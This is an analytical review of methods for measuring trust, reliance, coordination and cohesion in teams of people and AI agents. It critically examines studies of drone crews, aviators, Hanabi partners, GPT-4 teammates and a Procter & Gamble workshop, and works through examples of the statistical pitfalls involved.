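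The pupils of two soldiers who operated the same vehicle tended to widen and narrow together more than those of other pairs. Pairs whose pupil changes matched more closely also rated cohesion higher (0.23). Crowell and colleagues see this matching as a possible sign of who is working closely together. But pupils also respond to light, and two people operating one vehicle may have been looking at similar scenes.

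None of these measures is ready to replace a questionnaire. If 300 measures were unrelated to trust, about 15 would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, and the researchers compared them with several questionnaires, which allows more chance results. The pupil result comes from 203 observations of pairs, but all involve the same seven people, and the relationship was no longer significant when the researchers averaged the pairs within each of the 16 missions.

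Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, who recorded their 28 cadets' facial expressions, heart rate and communication, argue more modestly that neither performance nor self-report alone gives a full picture of team trust. This is a good reason to collect several kinds of data, but a researcher still can't tell from an unusual heart rate whether a cadet distrusts the robot, dislikes her partner or is worried about missing the target.

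### Stated trust and actual reliance

Reliance, which means using an AI's work or leaving a task to it, is often a more useful measure of trust than heart rate. Crowell and colleagues did not measure reliance directly, but they compared trust with how quickly each vehicle's crew hit a target after it came into view. They found no relationship for either trust in automation or trust in teammates, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.09.

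Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link more directly. Seventeen Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials on a flight simulator. They had to simultaneously keep a target in view, manage resources, answer radio messages and monitor the aircraft's systems. They could hand any of these tasks to automation designed to be 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the trial.

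The researchers recorded three kinds of behaviour:

- **Delegation:** the aviator turned on the automation without a prompt.
- **Compliance:** the aviator turned it on after a prompt.
- **Reliance:** how long the automation stayed on.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the Jian scale. Those with a greater tendency to trust automation rated it higher on the Jian scale, but neither questionnaire significantly predicted any of the three behaviours.

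The task mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio messages in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. A busy person may use automation she doesn't much trust because she can't do everything herself.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a link between trust and use. With one score per person, as on the first questionnaire, a correlation across 17 people has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant. The trials were also short, and the aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, so they may have considered both good enough.

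Other evidence suggests that stated trust and behaviour can agree. In an experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, participants showed more behaviours that indicate high trust when they reported high trust. The experiment used a new questionnaire intended for use in real time, while Ranes and colleagues asked about trust only at the end of each trial. The timing of the question could explain part of the disagreement, because an aviator who briefly distrusted the automation may not have mentioned it afterwards.

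### Relying on the AI at the right times

Relying more on an AI can help or hurt. In the simulator, the aviators' scores rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time they used the automation. But if an agent flatters people into trusting it without becoming more accurate, extra reliance will let more mistakes through. To judge whether reliance helped, a researcher therefore has to know when the AI was right.

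Suppose two analysts each receive 100 notes from the agent, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong:

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notes accepted | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong notes accepted | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |

Suppose two analysts each accept 80% of an AI agent's notes. The first accepts only 10% of the wrong notes, while the second accepts 80% of them and also rejects more of the correct ones. The second analyst can't tell correct notes from wrong ones, and a single trust score wouldn't reveal this because she isn't too trusting or too suspicious overall. Researchers should therefore report both the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of correct outputs that they reject.

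Checking needs its own count, because someone who accepts a note after reading the original bid has not relied on the agent in the same way as someone who accepts it unread. But frequent checking doesn't necessarily mean distrust. If a check always catches a mistake, it is worth making when:

chance of a mistake × cost of missing it > cost of checking

For example, suppose 5% of the notes are wrong, a missed mistake wastes three hours, and a check takes five minutes. Skipping the check wastes nine minutes on average, so the analyst should check, even if she trusts the agent more than any colleague she has worked with. If only 1% of the notes are wrong, skipping the check wastes less than two minutes on average, so she should usually skip it. How much checking is sensible depends on the agent's error rate and how serious its mistakes are, so a log of checks is hard to interpret without knowing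 both.

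## Measuring coordination from what the team does

Researchers can check a team's questionnaire answers against records of its messages and actions. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* gives two reasons to use such records. People may not remember the details of a task accurately afterwards, and stopping the task to question them can change how well they follow what is going on. These records also include what the AI teammate did.

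Counting messages is the easiest way to measure coordination, but one of the weakest. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, Josten (2026) accepts an exchange as evidence that a team is thinking together only if the message is relevant to the task, someone takes it up, and it changes the team's understanding, plans or coordination. An agent that posts the same note about a supplier four times raises the message count but probably doesn't change anyone's plan.

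### The timing of information

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Jamie Gorman, Nathan McNeese and others developed some of the best-known timing measures in experiments with simulated drone crews. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe three of these experiments. A navigator plans the route, a pilot controls the drone's heading, height and speed, and a photographer operates the camera. In most missions, the crew has 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets. For each target, three things should happen in order:

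1. **Information:** the navigator tells the pilot about the target.
2. **Negotiation:** the pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed.
3. **Feedback:** the photographer tells the others whether the photo is good.

The researchers calculate a coordination score for each target from the times of these events (*I*, *N* and *F*):

*κ* = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose the navigator sends the details at 10:00, the other two settle the height and speed at 11:00, and the photographer confirms a good photo at 11:30. The score is 90/30, or 3. If the navigator had sent the details at 11:15, the score would be 15/30, or 0.5. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated before it had the information.

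Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how fast a crew works. A crew that took twice as long over every step would also score 3, so a researcher should report the delays in seconds as well. The score also doesn't depend on whether the information was correct.

In the first experiment, ten all-human crews spoke to each other and ten used text chat. The text crews had lower coordination scores, but Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a different way of coordinating rather than a worse one, and the two groups' mission results did not differ significantly. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open text messages. Shorter delays were associated with better results, although the analysis seems to have treated 40 missions by the same ten text crews as independent.

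A researcher who wants to use the coordination score elsewhere has to know the right order of events in advance. For the two analysts ranking suppliers, that order might be that the agent posts a note, the analysts agree on what it means for the ranking, and one of them enters the result. If several orders would work equally well, an unusual score may only mean that the team improvised sensibly.

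### Planned disruptions

A team can look well coordinated just because nothing has gone wrong. Researchers therefore disrupt the work, for example by adding a target or cutting a communication link. According to *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, a disruption forces all members to readjust, even those it doesn't directly affect. The National Academies committee describes a method by Gorman and colleagues that tracks both the people and the machines before, during and after a disruption. The committee called such work promising but wanted more research to validate it.

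Gorman, Cooke and colleagues measure what they call coordinated awareness: whether a team notices a change in time and whether the members who need to act, and no others, deal with it. Suppose a supplier withdraws while the analysts are working and only the agent receives the email. In a team with good coordinated awareness, the agent would promptly tell the analyst who is judging delivery times, and she would remove the supplier. If all three stopped to discuss it, they would solve the problem but waste time.

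Cooke and colleagues used disruptions in their third experiment, which compared three kinds of pilot across 30 crews. The pilot was a program designed to imitate human thinking in some crews and a human novice in others. In the rest, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
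|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Updates on members' own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The mixed crews' mission scores did not differ significantly from those of the all-human novice crews, but the mixed crews processed each target less efficiently. Their odds of overcoming a disruption were also about 40% lower, though this gap was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. The experimenter's crews had about four times the novice crews' odds of overcoming a disruption and seven times the mixed crews'. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* cites research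 on a similar task in which mixed crews communicated more rigidly than all-human crews and did worse when they met unexpected barriers.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the mixed crews asked for information more than they volunteered it. Their counts only partly support this. The mixed crews did send fewer updates and repeat more requests, but they also asked fewer questions about each other's status, averaging 5.5 in the first mission and 5.8 in the fifth, while the novice crews averaged 14.2 and 7.4. A safer conclusion is that the mixed crews offered less information and had to repeat themselves more.

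People also had to follow templates when writing to the software pilot, so the results are a poor guide to how a mixed crew with a current agent would perform. The method is still useful, and the experiments offer some practical lessons for anyone who wants to reuse it:

- **Check that people notice the disruption.** In the second experiment, crews mostly failed to notice broken communication links, because a late reply is normal in text chat.
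- **Compare proportions, not totals.** Faster crews reached more of the planned disruptions, so they had more chances to overcome one.
- **Prefer counts of specific behaviour to general ratings.** Two observers agreed only moderately when rating teamwork from 1 to 5, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When they counted specific kinds of message, their kappa was 0.77.
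- **Report the agent's breakdowns.** The software pilot stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers replaced those mission scores with statistical estimates. An employer would want to know how the crews coped.

Grimm, Demit and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, measured how flexible drone crews were by using entropy, which is higher when a system is reorganising and lower when it is stable. In its simplest form, entropy depends on how often each pattern *i* occurs, as a proportion *p*:

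*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The entropy is 0 if the analysts always pass corrections along the same route, and 2 if they use four routes equally often. A low value could mean that the team is well practised or stuck in a routine, and a high one could mean that it is adapting or in chaos. Entropy that rises after a disruption and falls once the team has solved the problem is easier to interpret. *Assessing Team Effectiveness by How Players Structure Their Search* describes entropy as a way to find when a team's coordination is under strain.

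Some evidence links such measures to how well teams do. *Validating Measures of Team Reorganization and Interdependency in Response to Uncertainty* (2024) analysed a five-day experiment on managing air battles and found that measures of reorganisation and interdependency predicted team performance. The effects came mainly from how the teams used their technology, so a study that records only messages could miss them.

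### Good results without coordination

A team can get a good result without coordinating. The mission score in the drone experiments combines time spent in alarm states, missed targets and the rate of good photos. Crews with a software pilot scored as well as crews with a novice pilot, but they were less efficient at each target, which the mission score alone does not show.

A capable agent can also do badly because it has to work with people. Before the third experiment, the software pilot averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple programs as partners, better than the average human pilot. With human partners, it averaged 608. Its scores with people varied widely, so a few very bad missions may have lowered the average, but employers who had tested the agent only without people would have overestimated how well it worked with them.

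To find out whether a team outperforms its strongest member, a researcher needs to know how well that member does alone. Suppose the agent picks the best supplier 90% of the time by itself, and the two analysts do so 70% of the time without it. If the whole team also succeeds 90% of the time, the analysts may just be approving the agent's choice. A result of 96% would suggest that they contribute something, such as catching the agent's mistakes. But a team can also beat its best member by taking a simple vote, without exchanging any messages, so the researcher still has to check the log for coordination.

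The experimenter's crews had the best results, which Cooke and colleagues credit to the well-timed questions and messages. This is plausible, because the other two members were newcomers just like those in the novice crews. But the experimenter was also a better pilot, so timing can't explain the whole improvement. Adding crews with an equally skilled pilot who doesn't follow the script could separate the effect of timing from that of piloting skill.

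### Fluency in human-robot work

When a person and a robot handle physical objects together, researchers often measure fluency, which is how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. Researchers use video or sensors to record when each action starts and ends. Four common measures are the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, the time both are active, and the delay between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action. The delay is negative if the second action starts before the first ends.

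Suppose a person and a robot arm pack the emergency order, and the first two minutes look like this:

| Seconds | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Robot | Brings the first tray |
| 25–55 | Person | Checks and packs the first tray |
| 40–60 | Robot | Brings the second tray |
| 60–90 | Person | Checks and packs the second tray |
| 98–120 | Robot | Seals the box and moves it |

The person is active for 60 seconds and idle for 60, or 50% of the time. The robot is active for 62 seconds and idle for 58, or 48%. Both are active from second 40 to second 55, which is 12.5% of the time.

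The four delays are 5, −15, 0 and 8 seconds. The second is negative because the robot went to get another tray 15 seconds before the person had finished with the first one. This early start cancels out the two waits, so the average delay is only −0.5 seconds even though both partners were idle for 13 seconds. It is therefore better to report waits and overlaps separately than to average them.

Fluency measures don't show what a person is doing when they seem idle. The person might be bored, planning the next step or watching the robot arm in case it hits something. Simultaneous activity isn't always good, because two partners may both be busy doing the same job without knowing it. A pair can also score well on fluency while packing the wrong items.

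Some of these measures are less useful for a software agent. If the agent answers within seconds and is otherwise waiting, its idle time will be close to 100% however well the team works. It would be more useful to measure how long each of the two analysts has to wait for something she needs before she can continue.

### Group Communication Analysis

Many mixed teams work almost entirely through conversation, where start and end times provide little information. *Group Communication Analysis* (Dowell, Nixon and Graesser, 2018) introduced a method that uses the text, order and senders of a team's messages. It converts each message into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that messages about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity between two messages is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the messages have nothing in common.

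The method gives each member a score on six dimensions:

- **Participation** is the member's share of the messages minus an equal share. If the agent sends 20 of a three-member team's 40 messages, its score is 0.5 − 0.33, or 0.17.
- **Responsivity** is how similar a member's messages are to what the others have recently written.
- **Social impact** is how similar the others' later messages are to what the member wrote.
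- **Internal cohesion** is how similar a member's messages are to their own earlier ones. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the bond between members.
- **Newness** is how much of a message's content has not already come up, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- **Communication density** is the amount of meaningful content per word, calculated by dividing the length of the message's vector by the number of words.

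Dowell and colleagues expect productive members to score moderately on internal cohesion, because someone who always makes the same point isn't developing their ideas, and someone whose messages are unrelated to each other may have no consistent view.

*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to students who ranked items by their usefulness for survival after an emergency landing. The study compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent.

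| Average | AI teammate | Students with an AI | Students without an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Responsivity | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Internal cohesion | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Newness | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Communication density | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The AI sent more messages than its human teammates, repeated itself more and contributed less new content. Responsivity and social impact did not differ significantly between the groups. Choi and colleagues describe the AI as a dominant but socially detached organiser. They also found that students who had identified the AI tended to treat it as a secretary, asking it to read out the list or remind them what was left.

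The participation score understates how much the AI dominated because it counts messages regardless of length. The AI sent 40% of the messages but wrote roughly 70% of the words, averaging about 31 words per message compared with about 8 for its human teammates. These word figures assume that the published table swapped two of the word counts, which seems likely because the text makes clear that the AI's messages were the longest.

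Message length may also have affected the other scores. Long messages on one topic are likely to share many words, which raises internal cohesion, while a one-word answer can have a high density because it contains no filler. A fairer test would have the AI write messages as short as the students'. Choi and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies short, but it often didn't.

Similar vocabulary doesn't guarantee understanding either. At the end of one session, a student wrote "fire" to praise the team, and the AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon. Both messages mention fire, so the method would probably count the reply as responsive. A researcher should read a sample of exchanges with high responsivity scores to check whether people were building on each other's ideas.

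Dowell and colleagues tested the method on large sets of student discussions, but they measured a group's performance by how much of its conversation was on topic. Their results are weak evidence that the scores reflect good teamwork, since the analysts could discuss only suppliers and still choose the wrong one.

### Copying the AI's words

People who talk to each other tend to adopt the same words. Researchers can measure this alignment by choosing a set of things the team has to mention and calculating how often members use a particular term for each. If the agent calls a late delivery a "slippage" and the analysts use that word 6 of the 10 times they mention one, their alignment with the agent is 0.6.

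This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because people doing the same task need many of the same words anyway. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) addressed this in two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a version instructed to write either warmly or formally. An interviewer who didn't know which version each participant had used then talked to them face to face for about five minutes.

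The researchers counted how many of the chatbot's words each participant used in the interview. They then counted how many of the participant's words matched those that a chatbot with the other style had shown someone else. Participants shared an average of 3.00 words per utterance with their own chatbot and 2.79 with the other one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances.

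In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people solved a puzzle by video call while a voice assistant played recorded messages. Some teams heard helpful hints and others heard useless or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. When the assistant named an object, the researchers checked whether the team's use of that name rose more than its use of the assistant's names for other objects.

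For the main objects, it rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and had a human voice. It did not rise when the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic. Teams with an unhelpful assistant still picked up some of its words for minor objects, but this result is less certain because it comes from only two objects.

The assistant also affected what people talked about. Teams discussed an object more just after the assistant had mentioned it. Yet 77% of participants did not consider the assistant part of the team, and participants generally didn't trust it. People's use of an AI's words is therefore not evidence that they trust it or feel united with it.

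### When alignment is a fault

Shared wording saves time when everyone needs to refer to the same thing, but it can also spread a mistake. Suppose the agent's first note calls one supplier "the safe option" and both analysts adopt the phrase. Their alignment and the agent's social impact will both be high. But if the agent based the phrase on an old delivery record, the analysts may stop looking for problems with that supplier.

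All-human teams can also be closely aligned and wrong. The Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with a tanker in 2018, and Josten suggests that the people on the bridge may have shared a mistaken idea of the situation that their conversation kept confirming. Dowell and colleagues also cite a well-known finding that groups spend too much time on information that all members already have and too little on what only one of them knows.

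An AI can make this worse if it repeats what the team already believes. Riedl and colleagues warn that AI could narrow the range of ideas in a team. Their experiments measured words, attention and team bonds, but not the quality of decisions.

A researcher can separate useful alignment from harmful alignment by analysing names and judgements separately. Analysts can harmlessly copy the agent's abbreviation for a supplier, but if they also copy its description of that supplier as "the safe option", they are repeating a claim that someone should check. The researcher can count how many of the agent's judgements the analysts repeat without checking the evidence. High responsivity with low newness is another warning sign, because it may mean members are repeating each other without adding anything.

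## Whether reported team feeling tracks coordination and results

A researcher with both questionnaire answers and a log from the same teams can check whether the teams that feel most united also coordinate best. If they do, a few questions could sometimes replace a log that takes days to analyse. Psychologists have compared cohesion with results in human teams for decades and found a real but modest link. Few studies of teams of people and AI agents include both kinds of measure, and their findings are less consistent.

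### Cohesion and performance in human teams

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies into one estimate, and two early ones found a moderate correlation between cohesion and performance. It was 0.32 in Oliver's analysis of 14 studies and 0.36 in Evans and Dion's analysis of 16. In *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, Mullen and Copper (1995) advised caution about both figures because Oliver had left out laboratory groups, and Evans and Dion had sometimes used the strongest correlation a study offered. Mullen and Copper's own analysis of 49 studies found a small effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

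Even with a moderate correlation, an employer who expected the more cohesive teams to succeed would often be wrong. Suppose half the teams in a large set succeed. With a correlation of 0.32, 66% of the teams above the median for cohesion succeed, compared with 34% of those below it. With a correlation of 0.20, the figures are 60% and 40%.

Mullen and Copper attributed the link between cohesion and performance mainly to commitment to the task, and found that liking the other members and pride in the group contributed little. However, Beal and colleagues (2003) repeated the meta-analysis with newer methods in *Cohesion and performance in groups* and found that all three components were related to performance.

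The strength of the link also depends on how performance is measured. Beal and colleagues found that cohesion correlated more strongly with what teams did than with the outcomes they achieved, and more strongly with efficiency than with effectiveness. This makes sense because outcomes depend on many things a team doesn't control. The two analysts ranking suppliers could check every price and share every doubt, and the supplier they ranked first could still go bankrupt.

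If cohesion improves results by making coordination easier, it should matter more in hockey, where players depend on each other, than in marksmanship, where each competitor shoots alone. Mullen and Copper found no such difference between groups whose work required a lot of interaction and those whose work required little. But Beal and colleagues found that the correlation between cohesion and performance grew as members' work became more closely connected, and Gully, Devine and Whitney (1995), in *A Meta-Analysis of Cohesion and Performance*, also found that the link depended on how much members relied on each other. On balance, coordination probably explains part of the link. This evidence is indirect, however, because the studies compared kinds of task rather than how well teams coordinated.

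Success can also make a team more cohesive. Some of the studies in Mullen and Copper's analysis measured both cohesion and performance more than once, which made it possible to compare how strongly early cohesion correlated with later performance and how strongly early performance correlated with later cohesion. The comparison suggested that performance affected cohesion more directly than the reverse. It isn't conclusive, because both correlations also depend on how stable each measure is over time.

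Experiments suggest the same conclusion. When researchers tried to create cohesion in some groups and not in others, the effect on performance was weaker than the link found in studies that asked members how cohesive they felt. One explanation is that success had raised some of the ratings in those studies. Mullen and Copper offer two others: the experiments sorted groups into just "high" and "low" cohesion, which discards information, and they used strangers who had only just met.

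Later work supports the opposite direction. *There Is Light and There Is Darkness* (Marques-Quinteiro, Rico and colleagues, 2019) describes studies that followed teams over time, in which cohesion predicted later performance in the best model. Cohesion and performance probably influence each other, and a single questionnaire at the end of a task can't separate the two effects.

### Five weeks of a business game

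Marques-Quinteiro and colleagues tested the link between cohesion and coordination more directly. They followed 158 teams, most with four or five members, through a five-week competition in which each team ran a simulated company and made 66 decisions a week. At the end of the first week, members rated cohesion with three items, which covered being united in pursuing the team's goals, spending free time together and how important the team was to them. Every week, before seeing that week's results, they rated coordination with four items, such as "we share task related information with each other". The company's share price measured performance.

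| Week | First-week cohesion and reported coordination | First-week cohesion and share price | Reported coordination and share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.20 |

In the first week, more cohesive teams reported better coordination, but the correlation between cohesion and reported coordination fell every week after that. First-week cohesion did not predict a higher share price at any point. The published table marks one of the correlations of −0.02 as significant, but this must be a misprint, because a correlation across 158 teams needs a magnitude of about 0.16 to be significant.

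The high correlation in the first week may come partly from how people answer questionnaires. Members rated both cohesion and coordination themselves at about the same time, and someone excited about the competition may have given high marks for both. The information-sharing item measures whether members think they share information. Researchers could use a log to check whether they did, for example whether the finance manager saw the sales forecast before setting the budget.

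In the study's main model, cohesion had a negative indirect effect on performance growth through coordination growth. This may be because cohesive teams rated their coordination highly at the start and had less room to improve, rather than because cohesion harms teams. The published figures imply a correlation of roughly −0.3 between first-week cohesion and the change in reported coordination by the fifth week. Some of those teams may have come to rate their coordination more realistically.

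The correlation between reported coordination and share price rose over the weeks, but only to 0.20. Members may have become better judges of their own coordination. They may also have inferred it from their weekly results, assuming that a company with a rising share price must have a well-coordinated team.

### Game scores and preferred partners

In the card game Hanabi, partners depend on each other's hints and get a joint score out of 25. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play was trained through reinforcement learning, using a method intended to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Participants did not know which partner was which.

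The scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, just short of perfect, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

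After each game, participants also rated how well the team was playing. These ratings correlated with the score at about 0.28. Participants' ratings of their own play and of the AI's play were not significantly related to the score.

The players' preferences may have reflected differences in teamwork that the score didn't capture. One participant complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. A Hanabi score doesn't show whether a player used a hint, and a pair can recover from an ignored one or get lucky with the cards. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, perhaps because they knew what a partner should have done with each hint. Counting how often each AI acted on a hint would be a better test of whether the preferences tracked coordination.

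Favorable ratings in the experiment could also reflect a breakdown in teamwork. Some participants rated Other-Play as mentally undemanding, but their comments indicated that this was often because they had become frustrated and given up on working with it.

A larger study gave a more precise estimate. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight AI partners. The teamwork rating combined six items, covering topics such as trust, predictability and understanding each other's intentions. The rating's correlation with the score was 0.35, or 0.20 without a partner that moved at random. Some learned partners were among the most highly rated, so the 2021 result applied to Other-Play, not to learned partners in general.

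Participants could also press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the AI played a card, 43% followed a card the AI could have known was unplayable. Such moves were rare when the AIs played with each other. People were therefore reacting at least partly to real mistakes, and one glaring mistake may affect a person's opinion of a partner more than it affects the score.

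### Surveys and conversations from the same teams

Teams also need some shared knowledge of the task and of who does what, which researchers call team cognition. In a meta-analysis of 65 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team cognition was strongly and positively related to teams' behaviour, motivation and performance. Researchers can ask members whether they share an understanding, or measure the similarity of their mental models, which are their pictures of how the task works. One way to do this is to have each member rate how closely pairs of ideas are related, such as "late delivery" and "low price", and then see how well the ratings match.

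Asking people how well their team shares an understanding can give a different answer from measuring how similar their mental models are. Schelble and colleagues found that believing a teammate was artificial changed people's perception of team cognition but not the measured similarity of their mental models. An analyst who thinks a message came from an AI might feel that her team no longer understands the task in the same way, even though she and her colleague would rank the suppliers for the same reasons. But a measure of similarity can miss small changes, so the result doesn't prove that the belief had no effect on what people knew.

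*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon and colleagues, July 2026) compared surveys with conversation measures. The consultant Scott Graffius describes its design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The researchers scored the chats with Group Communication Analysis.

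The survey answers matched the conversations in several respects. Students in the mixed teams were less responsive to each other and reported less belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat. Message counts alone would have been misleading, because the AI sent the most messages but contributed the least new information.

The lower responsiveness may arise because a student in a mixed team has only one other student to respond to, while a student in an all-human team has two. If students respond to every teammate equally, half of their responses in a mixed team go to the AI, even if they are no less interested in other people. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but Graffius points out that the difference in group size remains. A third group, with just two students and no AI, would help separate the effect of adding an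 AI from the effect of removing a person.

The link between the AI's dominance and students' feelings is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked. Students who felt left out may have written less, which would have increased the AI's share of the conversation. The study also lacked a strong measure of decision quality. The study is therefore evidence that feelings of belonging and patterns of conversation can change together, but not that either affects results.

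In the earlier study by Choi and colleagues, where students ranked survival items, adding an AI did not significantly change students' responsivity. This result may differ because the score included responses to the AI, so it might barely change if students responded more to the AI and less to each other.

Unity among people can increase when they ignore the AI. In their experiment with a voice assistant, Riedl and colleagues estimated social cohesion from team members' use of pronouns such as "we" and "they". Teams with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding assistant picked up the fewest of its words but appeared the most cohesive. Teams with an unhelpful assistant that sounded human appeared less cohesive. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to exclude the robotic voice from their group. The experiment was small and needs repeating, but the pattern is a good reason to measure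 people's bond with each other separately from their alignment with the AI.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging.

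Independent experts rated the solutions, and participants rated their emotions before and after the task. The table gives the differences from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Quality of solution | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

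One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI did slightly better than pairs without it, but this difference was not significant. AI users also reported a larger rise in positive emotions and a fall in negative ones.

Neither the quality scores nor the emotions measure coordination. A pair could produce an excellent proposal because the partners combined their knowledge, or because one pasted in the chatbot's answer while the other watched. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's text in their final solutions. They may have worked hard on the prompts and checked the answers carefully, but the quality scores don't show who did what.

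The emotion score doesn't measure cohesion either. The positive items were enthusiasm, energy and excitement, the negative ones were anxiety, frustration and distress, and none was about teammates. An analyst might be delighted to finish early and still not want to work with the same colleague again.

In the same experiment, AI users were about nine percentage points less likely to expect their solution to be in the top 10%, even though their solutions were better on average. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for AI users, although the AI users' chosen ideas were still better on average. A team can therefore feel better and produce better work while getting worse at choosing among its ideas.

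The content of the solutions is the closest thing to evidence about coordination. Without AI, pairs tended to produce either technical or commercial proposals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think this reflected the views of the more influential partner. With AI, the proposals were more evenly spread between the two. This could mean that both partners had more of a say, but a chatbot can also write a balanced proposal without the partners talking to each other.

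The researchers recorded the prompts and transcribed the pairs' conversations, so a more direct test may be possible. For example, someone could count how often one partner raised a problem and the other changed the proposal in response, then check whether the pairs that did this most were also the most enthusiastic.

### Why a weak correlation can hide a stronger link

Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation to expect is:

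*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose the true correlation between cohesion and coordination is 0.50. The cohesion questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and the coordination measure, which comes from one short task, has a reliability of 0.50. The square root of 0.80 × 0.50 is about 0.63, so a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.50 × 0.63, or 0.32. She can divide the observed correlation by 0.63 to estimate the true one.

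This correction is easy to misuse. In the business game, the four coordination items had an alpha of 0.84 in the first week, but members of the same team often disagreed, and the reliability of the team's average was only 0.44. For cohesion, the two figures were 0.70 and 0.59. Correcting the first-week correlation of 0.56 with the alphas gives 0.73. Correcting it with the reliabilities of the team averages gives 1.10, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

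One likely reason is that the errors were related. If a member was in a good mood when she rated both cohesion and coordination, her mood would have raised both scores and strengthened the correlation. The formula assumes unrelated errors, so it is safer to use when the two measures come from different sources, such as a questionnaire and a log. Researchers should also report the uncorrected figure, because an employer who wants to predict coordination will have only scores that contain measurement error.

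Correcting for unreliable measurement also cannot create a link where there is none. In the business game, the correlation between cohesion and the final share price was −0.13, and adjusting for the reliability of the team's average cohesion score only changes it to about −0.17.

A correlation also depends on how much the teams differ. In the larger Hanabi study, including the partner that moved at random raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.35, because it added very bad games that everyone disliked. If a company studies only teams that have passed a demanding selection process, feelings and results may seem unrelated because all the teams are good.

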